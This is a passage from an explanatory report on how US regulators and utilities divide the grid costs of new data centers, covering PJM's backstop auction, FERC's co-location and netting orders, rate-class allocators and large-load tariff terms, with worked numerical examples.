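FERC accepted the plan on September 29 but suspended it for five months. According to the energy lawyer Ben Duwve, FERC ordered written hearings on how to divide the cost, what a utility owes if it leaves PJM, and how much security the load-serving entities must post. It also encouraged PJM to file a better version. PJM postponed the bidding, which was to start the next day, and FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

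PJM filed the new version on October 29. Under the new schedule in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), bidding would run from March 1 to March 28, 2027, and PJM would set the final quantity on April 28 and publish the results on May 10. The plan lowers the security that load-serving entities must post and keeps them responsible for their share if they leave PJM. It also removes a provision that let some city-owned utilities and cooperatives opt out. The revised plan still needs FERC's approval.

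Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase could be as small as 630 MW because utilities have cut their forecasts of large loads, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. At the ceiling price, that would cost $128 million a year. If Jefferies is right, most of the shortage in July came from data centers that utilities no longer expect by 2028. Customers will still pay the $325 that the auction set.

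### Who would pay for the backstop

Under the backstop contracts, plant owners would commit to PJM, and data centers would not sign. PJM has no money of its own, so it would bill the load-serving entities. Under the October filing, it would first divide the cost among its zones according to the growth in large loads between the actual summer peak of 2026 and the forecast for 2028/29. Each load-serving entity would then recover its share from its customers under state rules.

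PJM can't control that last step, because states have authority over retail rates. In October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail large loads that lack matching new generation, partly because it intruded on state authority (Howland (2026), *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM therefore says the backstop's success depends on states protecting their retail customers (Howland (2026), *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) urges PJM to make large new users pay for the generation built to serve them, but PJM can charge only the load-serving entity.

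Suppose PJM buys 2,000 MW at the ceiling price, for $405 million a year. One zone accounts for 800 MW of the 2,000 MW of growth, so its share is $162 million. Its existing customers buy 20 TWh a year, and the new data centers would buy 5.6 TWh at a load factor of 80%.

| Case | Data centers pay per kWh | A household using 900 kWh pays per month |
|---|---|---|
| State assigns the charge to new data centers | 2.9 cents | nothing |
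| State spreads the charge over all sales | 0.6 cents | $5.70 |
| Data centers never open, no contract protection | nothing | $7.29 |

A rule that assigns the charge to data centers handles the second case but not the third, where the state would have nobody to bill. The third case requires a data center to sign a contract with a minimum payment before the utility reports its load to PJM. States where customers choose their electricity retailer may also need a rule that still applies when a data center switches retailers. Boswall and colleagues wrote in August that every PJM state would need its own policy for passing the cost on to large loads and that none had adopted one.

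They also doubt that data centers have much reason to take part. A developer can avoid the charge by contracting for a new plant directly, and paying the charge doesn't get a data center connected any sooner. If many developers contract for their own plants, PJM can buy less. But if they go to another region after PJM has signed the contracts, PJM's other customers will pay for the plants.

Charging zones by their reported growth could improve the forecasts. In the example, reporting 800 MW costs a zone $162 million a year, which should discourage utilities from including speculative projects. The charge could also lead utilities to report too little growth, and if the unreported data centers were built anyway, customers in every zone would share the shortage.

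## Letting data centers supply themselves or cut their use

Utilities size power lines and plants for the hours of highest demand. A data center that takes little or no power from the grid in those hours requires much less new grid equipment. It can do this by running its own generators, locating beside an existing power plant, or agreeing to cut its use when the grid is strained.

| Arrangement | Costs that can disappear | Costs that remain | How other customers can still pay |
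|---|---|---|---|
| Generators on the data center's site | Utility power plants and most new lines | Backup from the grid | The data center gets the backup for free |
| Site beside an existing power plant | Some new lines | Replacing the power the plant used to sell to everyone | Capacity and energy prices rise |
| Interruptible service | Plants and lines needed only at the peak | The connection, and power in all other hours | The data center fails to cut its use when told to |

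### Generators on the site

In early 2026, 56 GW of on-site generation for data centers was under development, about three-quarters of it gas, according to an analysis cited in Latitude Media's *What happens when the biggest customer on the grid can walk away?* Speed is a large part of the appeal, since a developer can often install gas engines or turbines before the utility finishes a new line.

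A data center with no grid connection adds nothing to the utility's costs, but it can still affect other people's bills through the price of gas. Running 42 GW of gas generators at 80% of capacity would burn about 6 billion cubic feet of gas a day, nearly 6% of US production.

Most developers also want a grid connection, because generators break down. Suppose a 300 MW data center runs on four 75 MW turbines. A spare fifth turbine would cost $75 million to $225 million at Cappers' prices, or about $8 million to $24 million a year. Buying 75 MW of firm backup from the grid would cost $16 million a year, at the $100,000 per MW transmission rate used earlier and PJM's latest capacity price. The costs are similar, so a data center that can get the backup for free has a strong reason to skip the spare.

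PJM's rules made that possible by letting a utility or retailer subtract a customer's on-site generation from the customer's peak demand before PJM calculated the transmission charge, a practice called netting. If the 300 MW data center's turbines were all running at the peak, its demand counted as zero and it avoided $30 million a year in transmission charges. PJM still had to serve all 300 MW if the turbines failed, but it left that demand out of its plans for lines and power plants, as FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) explains. Netting did little harm when on-site generation came from rooftop solar panels.

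In December 2025 FERC found the netting rules unjust and unreasonable and told PJM to set a limit. In June 2026 it approved a limit of 50 MW per location. A 300 MW data center on ordinary service can now subtract at most 50 MW, so it pays for 250 MW, or $25 million. Customers with contracts in place on December 18, 2025 keep the old rules until those contracts end. FERC also exempted some factories that make their own heat and power and need no backup because production stops when the generator does.

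### Beside an existing power plant

A data center can instead connect directly to a power plant, on the plant's side of the point where it joins the grid. FERC calls this co-located load. The power travels a few hundred yards, so the data center may not need new long-distance lines. But an existing plant was already serving other customers, who then have to replace the power it supplied.

In the previous section's capacity market example, 5,000 MW of new data centers doubled other customers' annual cost to $9.5 billion. If those data centers contract with 5,000 MW of existing plants instead, that cheap supply leaves the auction, the same expensive plants have to replace it, and other customers again pay $9.5 billion. Co-location avoids this only if the plant is new or would otherwise have closed.

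Under the December order, an existing plant can't withdraw its capacity from the grid until the upgrades needed to keep the system reliable are in service, and the plant's owner pays for them, according to *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. This protects other customers from paying for the lines, but not from the higher capacity price.

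### The new kinds of transmission service

FERC also had to decide what a co-located data center owes for the grid it still uses. Utilities wanted to charge it for its whole demand, like any other customer. Developers argued that a data center that draws little from the grid should pay little. FERC agreed with the developers, provided that the data center really can limit what it draws. PJM must now offer three new services alongside ordinary network service:

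- **Interim service** gives a data center power when the grid has some to spare, until the upgrades for full service are complete. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* notes that the data center would otherwise probably have to wait for all the upgrades.
- **Firm contract demand** guarantees power up to a contracted number of megawatts and none above it.
- **Non-firm contract demand** also has a limit, but PJM can cut the customer off when the grid is short.

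The table shows what a 300 MW data center beside a 300 MW plant would pay each year, at $100,000 per MW for transmission and $325 per MW per day for capacity.

| Service | Transmission | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network service for 300 MW | $30.0 million | $35.6 million |
| Firm contract demand of 100 MW | $10.0 million | $11.9 million |
| Non-firm contract demand of 100 MW | Less than $10.0 million | None |
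| No grid power reserved | None | None |

The plant could offset much of the capacity charge in the first row by selling its own capacity in the auction. Non-firm customers pay no capacity charge because PJM doesn't have to buy capacity for them.

All co-located data centers must pay for regulation, the constant small adjustments that keep supply and demand balanced, and for black start, the ability to restart the grid after a blackout. The charges are based on their full demand, even if they draw no power from the grid. FERC was concerned that other customers, including households, would otherwise bear the whole cost.

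The June order filled in most of the terms. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) describes the main protections for other customers. The data center needs equipment that physically limits its withdrawals, because FERC doubted that fines alone would work. If it exceeds its limit, it pays twice the firm rate, and the money goes to the customers who complied. It loses the service if it fails a second time to cut its use when told to. A customer can't move from firm to non-firm service for five years, and it must give 42 months' notice. Otherwise it could buy firm service while capacity was cheap and drop it when the price rose, after PJM had already bought capacity for it.

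A data center that reserves no grid power still relies on the grid to keep its generators in step with everyone else's. FERC found too little evidence to justify a charge for this but invited utilities to propose one. PJM asked to start the new services in June 2029, and FERC urged it to consider an earlier date. Much of the protection will not take effect until the services start.

### Ireland's rule

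Data centers used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. In December 2025 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, decided that large new data centers must provide generation or storage, on or near the site, that matches the capacity they request. The generation must take part in the wholesale market, so it can serve other customers too. These data centers must also match 80% of their annual use with new renewable power generated in Ireland.

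Under this rule, a 300 MW data center adds 300 MW of supply along with its demand, and its owner bears the loss if the plant later proves unnecessary. A data center co-located with an existing plant, as in the United States, adds demand but no supply. Even under the Irish rule, the new supply may not fully match the demand. PJM would credit a 300 MW gas plant of its reference type with only 237 MW, so other plants would have to cover the difference. The Irish approach may also cost more in total, because each data center builds a fairly small plant instead of sharing a few large ones. It suits Ireland, a small system with limited connections to its neighbors, better than it would suit a region with spare capacity.

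### Cutting use when the grid is strained

Demand approaches its peak in only a few hours a year. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., Duke University, 2025) estimates that the existing US power system could serve 76 GW of new constant demand if the new customers cut their annual use by 0.25%. That is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours, though most of the cuts would be partial. Latitude Media cites a similar estimate that cutting use on 15 peak days a year could free 6% to 17% of system capacity.

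These estimates cover what power plants could supply, not whether the lines in a particular place could carry it. A region like PJM, which is already short of capacity, has less room than the national figure suggests. The data centers would also raise wholesale energy prices by running in the hours when they aren't cutting their use. If the average price rose by $1 per MWh, a utility that buys 10 TWh a year on the market would pay $10 million more.

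PJM already pays some customers to cut their use in emergencies, an arrangement called demand response. These customers won commitments for about 7.8 GW in the auction for 2027/28, according to a statement published by FERC. At that auction's price, they earn about $950 million a year. The service is worth the money only if the customers respond. In October, FERC conditionally accepted new penalties for demand response customers in MISO that fall short of their commitments, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* (2026).

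Southwest Power Pool (SPP) has designed a conditional service for large loads. A data center can connect before it has firm transmission and enough generation if it accepts that SPP may interrupt it. The service complements the quicker study process for large loads that FERC approved in January 2026. Power Magazine's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026) describes that process and an optional fast track for the power plants that would serve those loads. A conditional customer can start operating early without making others pay for a rushed plant. The risk is that once the data center employs people and serves customers, it will ask the regulator not to interrupt it.

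### PJM's curtailment proposal

In August 2026 PJM proposed making interruption the default for new data centers that don't bring enough generation. Under its Interim Resource Adequacy Service, a data center could connect without new capacity, but the part of its demand that new capacity didn't cover would be cut first. PJM's market monitor had asked for a stricter rule, a queue that would keep large loads off the grid until there was enough capacity and transmission for them, but RTO Insider reports that FERC denied the complaint.

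PJM would have divided the cuts among zones in proportion to their uncovered new load, according to the American Public Power Association. If the region needed to shed 2,000 MW, and one zone had 6,000 MW of uncovered data centers and another had 2,000 MW, the first would cut 1,500 MW and the second 500 MW. The utilities would then reduce power to particular customers. These cuts would come before PJM called on the customers it pays for demand response, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*.

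The plan would have put the risk of a shortage on the new customers who increased that risk, and other customers would not have had to buy capacity for them. At $325 per MW per day, every 1,000 MW left out of the auction saves $119 million a year, not counting any effect on the auction price.

FERC rejected the plan on October 9 because parts of it appeared to be outside federal authority and PJM had not shown that the rest was fair and nondiscriminatory. Under the plan, two identical data centers could have been treated differently because one opened later. The problem of federal authority is harder to fix, since states regulate service to retail customers. FERC did accept PJM's definition of a large load and a registry of such customers. A state commission could use the registry to write its own interruption rule and would have clearer authority to do so than PJM.

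### Whether AI operators can afford to stop

The main objection to interruptible service is that AI servers are too expensive to leave idle. Suppose a data center and its servers cost $40 million per MW, and the owner writes off that cost over five years. Each MW costs $8 million a year, or about $913 an hour. Electricity costs about $52 per MWh at EIA's forecast wholesale price, so no ordinary increase in the hourly price would persuade such an operator to shut down.

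But the operator should compare the cost of stopping with the cost of capacity. Shutting down for 22 hours would cost about $20,000 per MW in idle equipment, while a year of capacity at $325 per MW per day costs about $119,000. On these assumptions, interruption is cheaper up to 130 hours a year. If lost revenue were twice the cost of the idle equipment, the break-even point would be 65 hours, still above 22. Interruptible service is even more attractive if it lets the data center open a year earlier.

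Operators can sometimes cut their power use without stopping all computing. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Colangelo and colleagues cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours by slowing or pausing less urgent jobs. The same year, Google agreed with TVA and Indiana Michigan Power to reduce its AI computing when electricity demand is high. Neither case proves that a gigawatt campus could do the same, and a data center answering users in real time can postpone less of its work than one training a model.

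Data centers can also cut their grid use by running backup generators. On July 22, 2026, data centers in PJM with nearly 3.9 GW of demand switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance on a transmission line, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). That is more than half of the 6,831 MW shortage in the July auction. Large amounts of demand can therefore leave the grid quickly, but PJM hadn't asked for the switch, and the sudden drop disturbed voltage and frequency across the eastern US. Planned cuts would need to be gradual. Air pollution permits also limit how long many diesel generators can run.

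So the objection holds for frequent or long interruptions, but not for interruptions totaling a few dozen hours a year. Few data centers have been offered a deal on those terms. Latitude Media examined 25 data center tariffs in 19 states and found that they focus on protecting other customers from unpaid costs and largely ignore flexibility. An ordinary demand charge doesn't reward data centers for cutting use when the grid is strained, because it depends on the customer's own monthly peak. A 100 MW data center that drops to 50 MW for the grid's four worst hours of the month still pays for 100 MW. To reward the cut, a tariff would have to base part of the bill on use during the system's peak hours or offer a lower rate to customers that accept interruption.

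## Dividing the costs among classes of customers

After a state commission decides how much a utility may collect, it divides the total among rate classes. In the example used throughout this section, households pay from $299 million to $480 million of the same $800 million in transmission costs, depending on how the commission measures their share.

### From the total to a class's share

The utility starts with a cost-of-service study, which Cappers breaks into three steps. The utility sorts its costs by function, such as generation, transmission and distribution. It classifies each cost by what drives it: energy (the kWh customers use), demand (the kW they draw at the peak) or the number of customers. Then it works out each class's share of that driver. The measure it uses for the share is the allocator, and

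class's bill = sum over all cost pools of (class's share of the allocator × cost of the pool)

Here is the calculation for the households of a utility that has no data centers yet.

| Cost pool | Annual cost | Allocator | Households' share | Households pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel and purchased power | $900 million | Energy | 50% | $450 million |
| Power plants | $1,000 million | Demand at the system peak | 60% | $600 million |
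| Transmission | $600 million | Demand at the system peak | 60% | $360 million |
| Distribution | $800 million | Each class's own peak | 70% | $560 million |
| Meters and billing | $100 million | Number of customers | 90% | $90 million |
| Total | $3,400 million | | | $2,060 million |

Households use half the energy but pay 61% of the cost, mostly because they use more at the peak and rely on the local wires.

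Much of the argument in a rate case is about the middle step. Fuel costs clearly depend on energy use. A power plant is harder to classify, because a utility needs capacity for the peak but also pays extra for an efficient plant, or a solar farm, to save fuel all year. If the commission decided that energy drives half the cost of the power plants, households would pay $550 million for them instead of $600 million, and customers that use power around the clock would pay more.

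### A data center joins the transmission pool

For example, the utility divides the $600 million transmission pool among customer classes in proportion to coincident peak, which is each class's demand in the hour when the whole system's demand is highest. Households account for 6,000 of the 10,000 MW. Then a 2,000 MW data center joins the system and needs new lines.

| Case ($ million a year) | Pool | Households | Other businesses | Data center |
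|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | 600 | 360 | 240 | none |
| New lines cost $200 million | 800 | 400 | 267 | 133 |
| New lines cost $100 million | 700 | 350 | 233 | 117 |
| New lines cost $200 million, data center cuts its use in the measured hour | 800 | 480 | 320 | 0 |
| New lines cost $200 million, direct assignment | 800 | 360 | 240 | 200 |

In the second row, households' share of the peak falls from 60% to 50%, but they pay $40 million more because the pool of costs grows by a third. The new lines cost $100,000 per MW, compared with $60,000 for the old grid. If the new lines cost $120 million, or $60,000 per MW, households would pay the same as before. In the third row, they pay $10 million less.

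Households pay the most in the fourth row. The utility has spent the same $200 million, but the data center was off during the one hour used to divide the costs, so everyone else pays for its lines. If households buy 21.9 TWh a year, the additional $120 million adds about $4.90 a month to the bill of a household using 900 kWh a month, compared with $1.60 in the second row.

Direct assignment leaves other customers' costs unchanged, but the data center pays nothing toward the existing grid, which it also uses. The commission could also charge it a share of the existing grid's costs. Because the data center accounts for 2,000 of the 12,000 MW, its share would be $100 million, and households' bill would fall to $300 million. The data center would owe $150,000 per MW in total, more than twice the average, and would object that it was paying twice.

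*Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) reports that direct assignment also works better for local projects than for regional upgrades, which are harder to trace to one data center. Virginia makes a similar distinction. On July 31, 2026, its commission ordered Dominion, the state's largest utility, to make customers with new or expanding large loads pay up front for the substations and lines that connect them to the bulk transmission system, if the utility would not otherwise have built those facilities. The commission did not settle how to divide broader transmission costs, according to TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links*. In September, Utility Dive's *Microsoft could challenge data center cost allocation* (2026) reported that Microsoft had kept open the option of appealing.

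### Which measure of demand

The commission has to choose an allocator for the costs that stay in the pool. Suppose the data center averages 1,700 MW, while households average 2,500 MW but reach 6,600 MW at their own peak. Other businesses average 2,500 MW and peak at 4,400 MW. The table shows four ways to divide the $800 million pool.

| Allocator | What it measures | Households pay | Data center pays |
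|---|---|---|---|
| Coincident peak | Demand when the whole system peaks | $400 million | $133 million |
| Class peak | Each class's own highest demand, whenever it occurs | $406 million | $123 million |
| Average and excess | A mix of average use and the amount by which a class's peak exceeds it | $397 million | $130 million |
| Energy | kWh over the year | $299 million | $203 million |

Dominion uses the average and excess method, which combines each class's share of average use with its share of the "excess", the gap between a class's peak and its average. Dominion weights the first share by the system's load factor, here 56%, and the second by the remaining 44%. Because the data center runs steadily, it has 25% of the average use but only 5% of the excess, and its weighted share is 16%.

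The three methods based on peaks assign similar costs to the data center as long as it is running when the system peaks. If it switches off in that hour, the coincident-peak method assigns it nothing, while the class-peak and average-and-excess methods still assign it more than $120 million.

Allocating costs by energy use rather than coincident peak would save households about $100 million. Data centers would object that utilities size lines for the highest flow, not for the kWh they carry over a year, which is true of most transmission. The energy method is easier to justify for lines built to bring in cheap power at all hours. It also has the practical advantage that customers can avoid the charge only by using less electricity.

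### Texas and its four peaks

On the separate grid that serves most of Texas, the state commission divides transmission costs among distribution utilities based on each utility's average demand during four 15-minute intervals, the system peaks of June, July, August and September. Large customers whose own charges follow the same measure can pay much less the next year by cutting their use in those intervals.

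Data centers can't know in advance which interval will be the peak, so they have to cut their power use on every day that seems likely to have it. In the example, running through the peaks costs the data center about $67,000 per MW a year. On the previous section's assumptions, an idle MW costs about $913 an hour. If the data center shuts down for ten hours per peak to be sure of covering each one, it spends about $37,000 per MW to avoid the $67,000. It could spend less by using its own generators or batteries.

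Data centers that cut their use at peak times argue that they don't cause the cost of lines built to meet the peak. That would be a good argument if the cuts were mandatory, but a customer that cuts voluntarily can stop whenever the savings no longer justify it, so planners still have to build for its full demand. Some lines also serve purposes that have little to do with peak demand, such as connecting a new campus or carrying wind power across the state.

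Senate Bill 6, which Texas enacted in June 2025, ordered the commission to evaluate whether the four-peak method still assigns transmission costs appropriately. The commission must consider alternatives, including peaks in other seasons and measurement periods of different lengths, and has until December 31, 2026, to amend its rules.

Measuring more peaks would make the charge harder for data centers to avoid. With twelve monthly peaks, a data center that cut its use only in the four summer months would pay $94 million of the $800 million instead of nothing, and households would pay $424 million instead of $480 million. Cutting use for ten hours around each of the twelve peaks would cost the data center about $110,000 per MW in idle equipment, more than the charge it would avoid. But using twelve peaks would also weaken customers' incentive to cut their use on the hottest days, when cuts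 are most useful.

### The case for and against a separate class

Utilities have traditionally put data centers in the same class as factories and other big customers. But a class should contain customers that cost about the same per unit to serve, and data centers differ from factories in size, in how steadily they use power and above all in how fast their demand is growing. When both are in one class, nobody can tell whether data centers are covering their own costs, and factories may be paying part of those costs.

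The commission can also attach contract terms to a separate class, such as minimum payments, which the next section covers. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) concludes that the new tariffs for large loads are the strongest tool available for protecting against the cost of projects that fail.

Data center companies reply that existing rates work. The developer CloudHQ relies on the fixed-cost argument from the first section, which applies when the existing system can largely serve the new customer. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consulting firm E3, supports the companies' position, finding no evidence in studies so far that other customers have subsidized data centers. But it adds that utilities need to update their cost allocation regularly to prevent such subsidies.

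The most specific evidence concerns Dominion. E3's *Large loads and data centers* estimates that growth in data center demand cost the utility about $704 million to serve in 2023, while the utility's allocators assigned data centers about $763 million. E3 (2026) discloses that CloudHQ commissioned the study, and 2023 came before the jump in capacity prices. The comparison also uses the costs assigned to data centers, which may differ from what they paid. If they paid 8% less than they were assigned, the $59 million margin would disappear.

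The Harvard Electricity Law Initiative's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), which reviews nearly 50 commission proceedings, casts doubt on utilities' assurances that other customers are isolated from data center costs. It points out that regulators face political pressure to approve projects that elected officials have already celebrated, and that technology companies tell regulators they could build elsewhere.

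A separate class faces three practical objections. State law generally forbids utilities to discriminate between similar customers, so a commission has to explain why a data center should pay a different rate from a steel mill with the same usage. Any threshold gives customers a reason to stay just below it. A class with only a few members is also unstable. If a fifth of the 2,000 MW in the example closed, the remaining customers would cover its share of the cost of the lines, and households would pay $414 million instead of $400 million.

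The main limitation of a new class is that it doesn't by itself change what households pay. In the example, the data center and other businesses owe a combined $400 million whether they are in one class or two, so the split changes only how much of that each pays. Factories benefit first, and households benefit only if the commission also changes the allocator or assigns the cost of growth to the new class.

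### Virginia's GS-5 class

On November 25, 2025, the Virginia State Corporation Commission created a class called GS-5 for Dominion's largest steady customers. Its *Final Order* (2025) limits the class to customers with a demand of at least 25 MW on a contiguous site and a load factor of at least 75%. The class takes effect on January 1, 2027, and new members will sign 14-year contracts with minimum charges.

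The definition does not mention data centers, which helps with the discrimination problem. The commission justified the class on the basis of cost causation and usage. A factory that runs one shift falls outside the class, but so does a data center with a 72% load factor, which would stay in GS-4, the existing class for large customers.

Dominion's cost-of-service study calculates the return the utility earns from each class of customers by subtracting the operating costs assigned to the class from its payments, then dividing the result by the rate base assigned to it. A class with a low return is paying less than its share.

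| Group of customers | Return in 2024, all functions | Return in 2024, transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Future GS-5 members | 6.28% | 3.01% |
| Remaining GS-4 members | 20.75% | 22.41% |

For comparison, the commission allowed Dominion a 9.8% return on equity, and equity makes up about 52% of its capital. If its debt costs 4.5%, the overall allowed return is about 7.3%. GS-5 customers were therefore paying too little to provide that return, falling about one percentage point short overall and much further short on transmission. On every $1 billion of transmission investment assigned to them, Dominion earned about $43 million a year less before taxes than it would have at the average return. Only outdoor lighting had a lower return.

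In a single class, the low and high returns would partly cancel out. If the GS-5 customers used $1 billion of rate base and the other GS-4 customers used $500 million, the combined return would be 11.1%, and large customers as a group would seem to be paying more than their share.

These returns depend on the average and excess method, which the commission no longer considers adequate for a system where data centers drive the growth. It told Dominion to present three alternatives in its 2027 rate case, including one that borrows from a coincident peak method using at least six monthly peaks. In the transmission example, switching fully to coincident peak would raise the data center's share only from 16.3% to 16.7%. The result for Dominion will depend on when its classes peak, but this change alone probably won't help households much. Assigning growth costs to the class that is growing would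 make a bigger difference.

Advocates made a similar but stronger complaint. Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) criticizes the commission for leaving the assignment of power plant costs to the 2027 case. Consumer advocates quoted in Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Approve New Dominion Rates, Assign More Costs to Data Centers* said the new terms don't go far enough to protect households. The commission kept the division of revenue among classes that its staff recommended, so the low return on data centers didn't lead to an immediate correction.

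Large customers can also leave the ordinary rate for generation. Under two Dominion schedules, MBR and SCR, they pay prices based on PJM's wholesale market instead of the average cost of Dominion's plants. This need not raise other customers' costs as long as the participants' demand is no larger than what Dominion buys on the market. Suppose their demand is 500 MW larger, and market power is $10 per MWh cheaper than Dominion's own. At a load factor of 80%, the extra 500 MW would use 3.5 TWh a year, and other customers would have to make up $35 million a year. The commission set no cap, but it told Dominion to keep participation below the amount it buys on the market.

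### Charging for growth in Oregon and Québec

Oregon's POWER Act, House Bill 3546 of 2025, requires the state's utility commission to create a separate class for data centers and similar facilities that use more than 20 MW. Rates for the class must reflect the cost of serving it, and contracts must last at least ten years. The law covers investor-owned utilities, so it doesn't apply to data centers that buy from cooperatives.

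The commission still has to decide what serving data centers costs. Portland General Electric, the state's largest utility, proposed a "peak growth modifier", which would put more of the cost on classes whose peak demand is growing. In a simple version, the old $600 million pool stays divided as it was. If the system's peak grows by 2,500 MW, with 2,000 MW coming from the data center, 300 MW from households and 200 MW from other businesses, the classes split the $200 million of new cost in those proportions.

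| Method ($ million a year) | Households | Other businesses | Data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincident peak, one pool | 403 | 269 | 128 |
| New cost divided by growth | 384 | 256 | 160 |

Growth allocation doesn't require tracing each line to a customer, so it is useful for regional upgrades that can't be directly assigned. But a town that adds houses also pays the higher cost of growth, while a class that stopped growing years ago keeps paying the lower cost of older lines. Data centers can reasonably argue that a megawatt of new heat pumps should be treated the same as a megawatt of servers, and applying the method consistently would require that.

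Québec has a similar problem with the cost of power plants. Government-owned Hydro-Québec gets most of its electricity from old dams, and the law reserves up to 165 TWh a year of it for Québec customers at a low price. New supply costs much more. Hydro-Québec has sought a separate rate for large data centers, well above what other large industrial customers pay.

Suppose existing power costs 3 Canadian cents per kWh and data centers need another 10 TWh that costs 10 cents per kWh. If all customers pay the average cost, the rate rises to 3.4 cents. The data centers then pay $340 million for power that costs $1 billion, and other customers pay the remaining $660 million. If the data centers pay 10 cents per kWh instead, they cover the whole cost.

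An American commission that divides a pool of costs by peak demand charges a new customer the average cost of old and new equipment. Québec's approach comes closer to charging the cost of the new supply alone. It makes the most sense on a system with cheap old plants, where new supply costs the most relative to the average. On an expensive system, it could charge data centers less than the average, and they would contribute less to the fixed costs they share with other customers.

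### Old sales and new costs

Even a fair division of costs can produce high rates if the cost and sales figures come from different years. In an opinion article, *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Edward Burgess of the consulting firm Current Energy Group argues that some utilities combine updated costs with older, lower sales to "lock in" higher rates (Burgess, 2026).

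In the first section's example, a data center added $50 million to a utility's fixed costs and 0.70 TWh to its sales of 10 TWh.

| Costs and sales the commission uses | Average rate |
|---|---|
| Old costs, old sales | 13.0 cents |
| New costs, new sales | 12.8 cents |
| New costs, old sales | 13.5 cents |

Customers would pay the last rate if the data center had never opened. A household using 900 kWh a month pays about $6 a month more than it should. If the data center pays the same average rate, the utility collects about $74 million a year more than its costs, and its shareholders keep the money until the next rate case unless the state requires refunds.

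The mismatch can arise without bad intent when the test year is in the past. A substation that enters service a month after the test year ends is a known change, and the utility has good reason to include its cost but much less reason to include the sales that the substation makes possible.

Utilities reasonably point out that, because they have to build early, setting rates from old costs and old sales would leave them short of money during construction. Burgess says that when revenue is growing rapidly, regulators should have utilities absorb more of this initial cost and risk. Correcting the sales figure lowers rates only if the new customer brings in more than it costs to serve. The modeled utility in *The Untapped Grid* (2026) has to raise all its rates by 1.4% if demand grows but it uses its system no more fully than before. If it uses the system 10% more fully, rates fall by 3.4%.

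The remedy is to take costs and sales from the same period. Virginia's commission did this for 2026 and 2027. It found that Dominion hadn't shown that all its forecast spending on data centers would happen in those years, so it took both spending and revenue from a scenario limited to projects with signed service agreements or with signed or pending construction authorizations. Dominion can seek to recover further spending later if more projects go ahead. For the next review, it has to forecast revenue and investment together for large, steady customers.

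A forecast test year can produce the same windfall, because the utility writes the forecast and can underestimate sales and overestimate costs. A later review of actual earnings can catch this. Virginia's commission reviews each two-year period, and for 2023 and 2024 it found that Dominion had earned less than its authorized return.

### How complicated the method should be

A Minnesota law is supposed to keep other customers from paying any of data centers' electricity costs. In October 2026 the state's attorney general warned that Google's planned data center in Pine Island could still cost customers of Xcel Energy, the local utility, "billions" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison's office raises concerns about energy costs and transparency*, 2026). Whether the law protects those customers depends on which costs the utility counts as the data center's.

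That pushes commissions toward more detailed methods, with separate pools for old and new plants, credits for flexibility and adjustments for growth. Joseph Sullivan, vice chair of Minnesota's commission, said in an interview for *Utilities should consider ‘taking a breather’ from rate cases* (Howland, 2026) that he is concerned data center cost allocation is becoming too complex.

His concern is reasonable, because each additional step in a cost-of-service study needs an assumption, and the utility usually makes it. A consumer advocate with two analysts can check whether households account for 6,000 of 10,000 MW, but may not be able to check an hourly model of which plants the utility would have built without a data center. A simple rule also has a drawback, since one coincident peak is easy to understand but, as the Texas case shows, also easy to avoid. Virginia's order offers a useful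 compromise by requiring Dominion to supply its new studies as working files that others can run and fully replicate.

Pausing rate cases, Sullivan's other suggestion, would keep rates from rising and let utilities use the revenue from new data centers to pay for new equipment. But each customer class's share of costs would stay as set in the last case. If data centers grew from 2% to 15% of peak demand in the meantime, nobody would have checked whether their rates still cover the cost of serving them.

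## Writing the contract with the data center

A fair division of costs protects households only if the data center opens, grows on schedule and stays. Utilities try to ensure this with a long contract, and many now publish the terms in a large-load tariff so that all large customers sign roughly the same contract.

### Which customers have to sign

The special terms apply only to customers above a certain size. A low threshold includes ordinary factories, while a high one leaves out data centers big enough to need their own lines. When the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission wrote a model tariff for the state's utilities, the proposed thresholds ranged from 1 MW (for small utilities) to 200 MW, according to its *Interconnection and Tariffs for Large Load Customers* (2026). The commission chose 50 MW for a single customer and 100 MW for a group of customers close together.

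The gap between those numbers is a weakness because a developer could put two 49 MW buildings side by side, each under its own company, and stay below both limits. The state's consumer advocate wanted both limits set at 25 MW, and the Philadelphia utility PECO wanted both at 50 MW. The commission kept its numbers but let utilities apply the terms to smaller customers case by case. It also refused to subtract on-site generation, so a 60 MW data center with 20 MW of its own turbines still has to sign.

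In Ohio, the dispute was over whether the tariff should apply only to data centers. AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, limited its tariff to data centers above 25 MW. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the state's manufacturers proposed softer terms for all customers above 50 MW (Evans, *Ohio regulators turn down appeal, OK utility's data center billing plan*, 2025). The commission sided with the utility because it found that data centers "pose a different type of risk" (quoted by EPRI). The tariff does not cover the manufacturers, but they fear that a utility could single them out next, and they have appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court (Marietta Times, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, 2026).

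### The minimum bill

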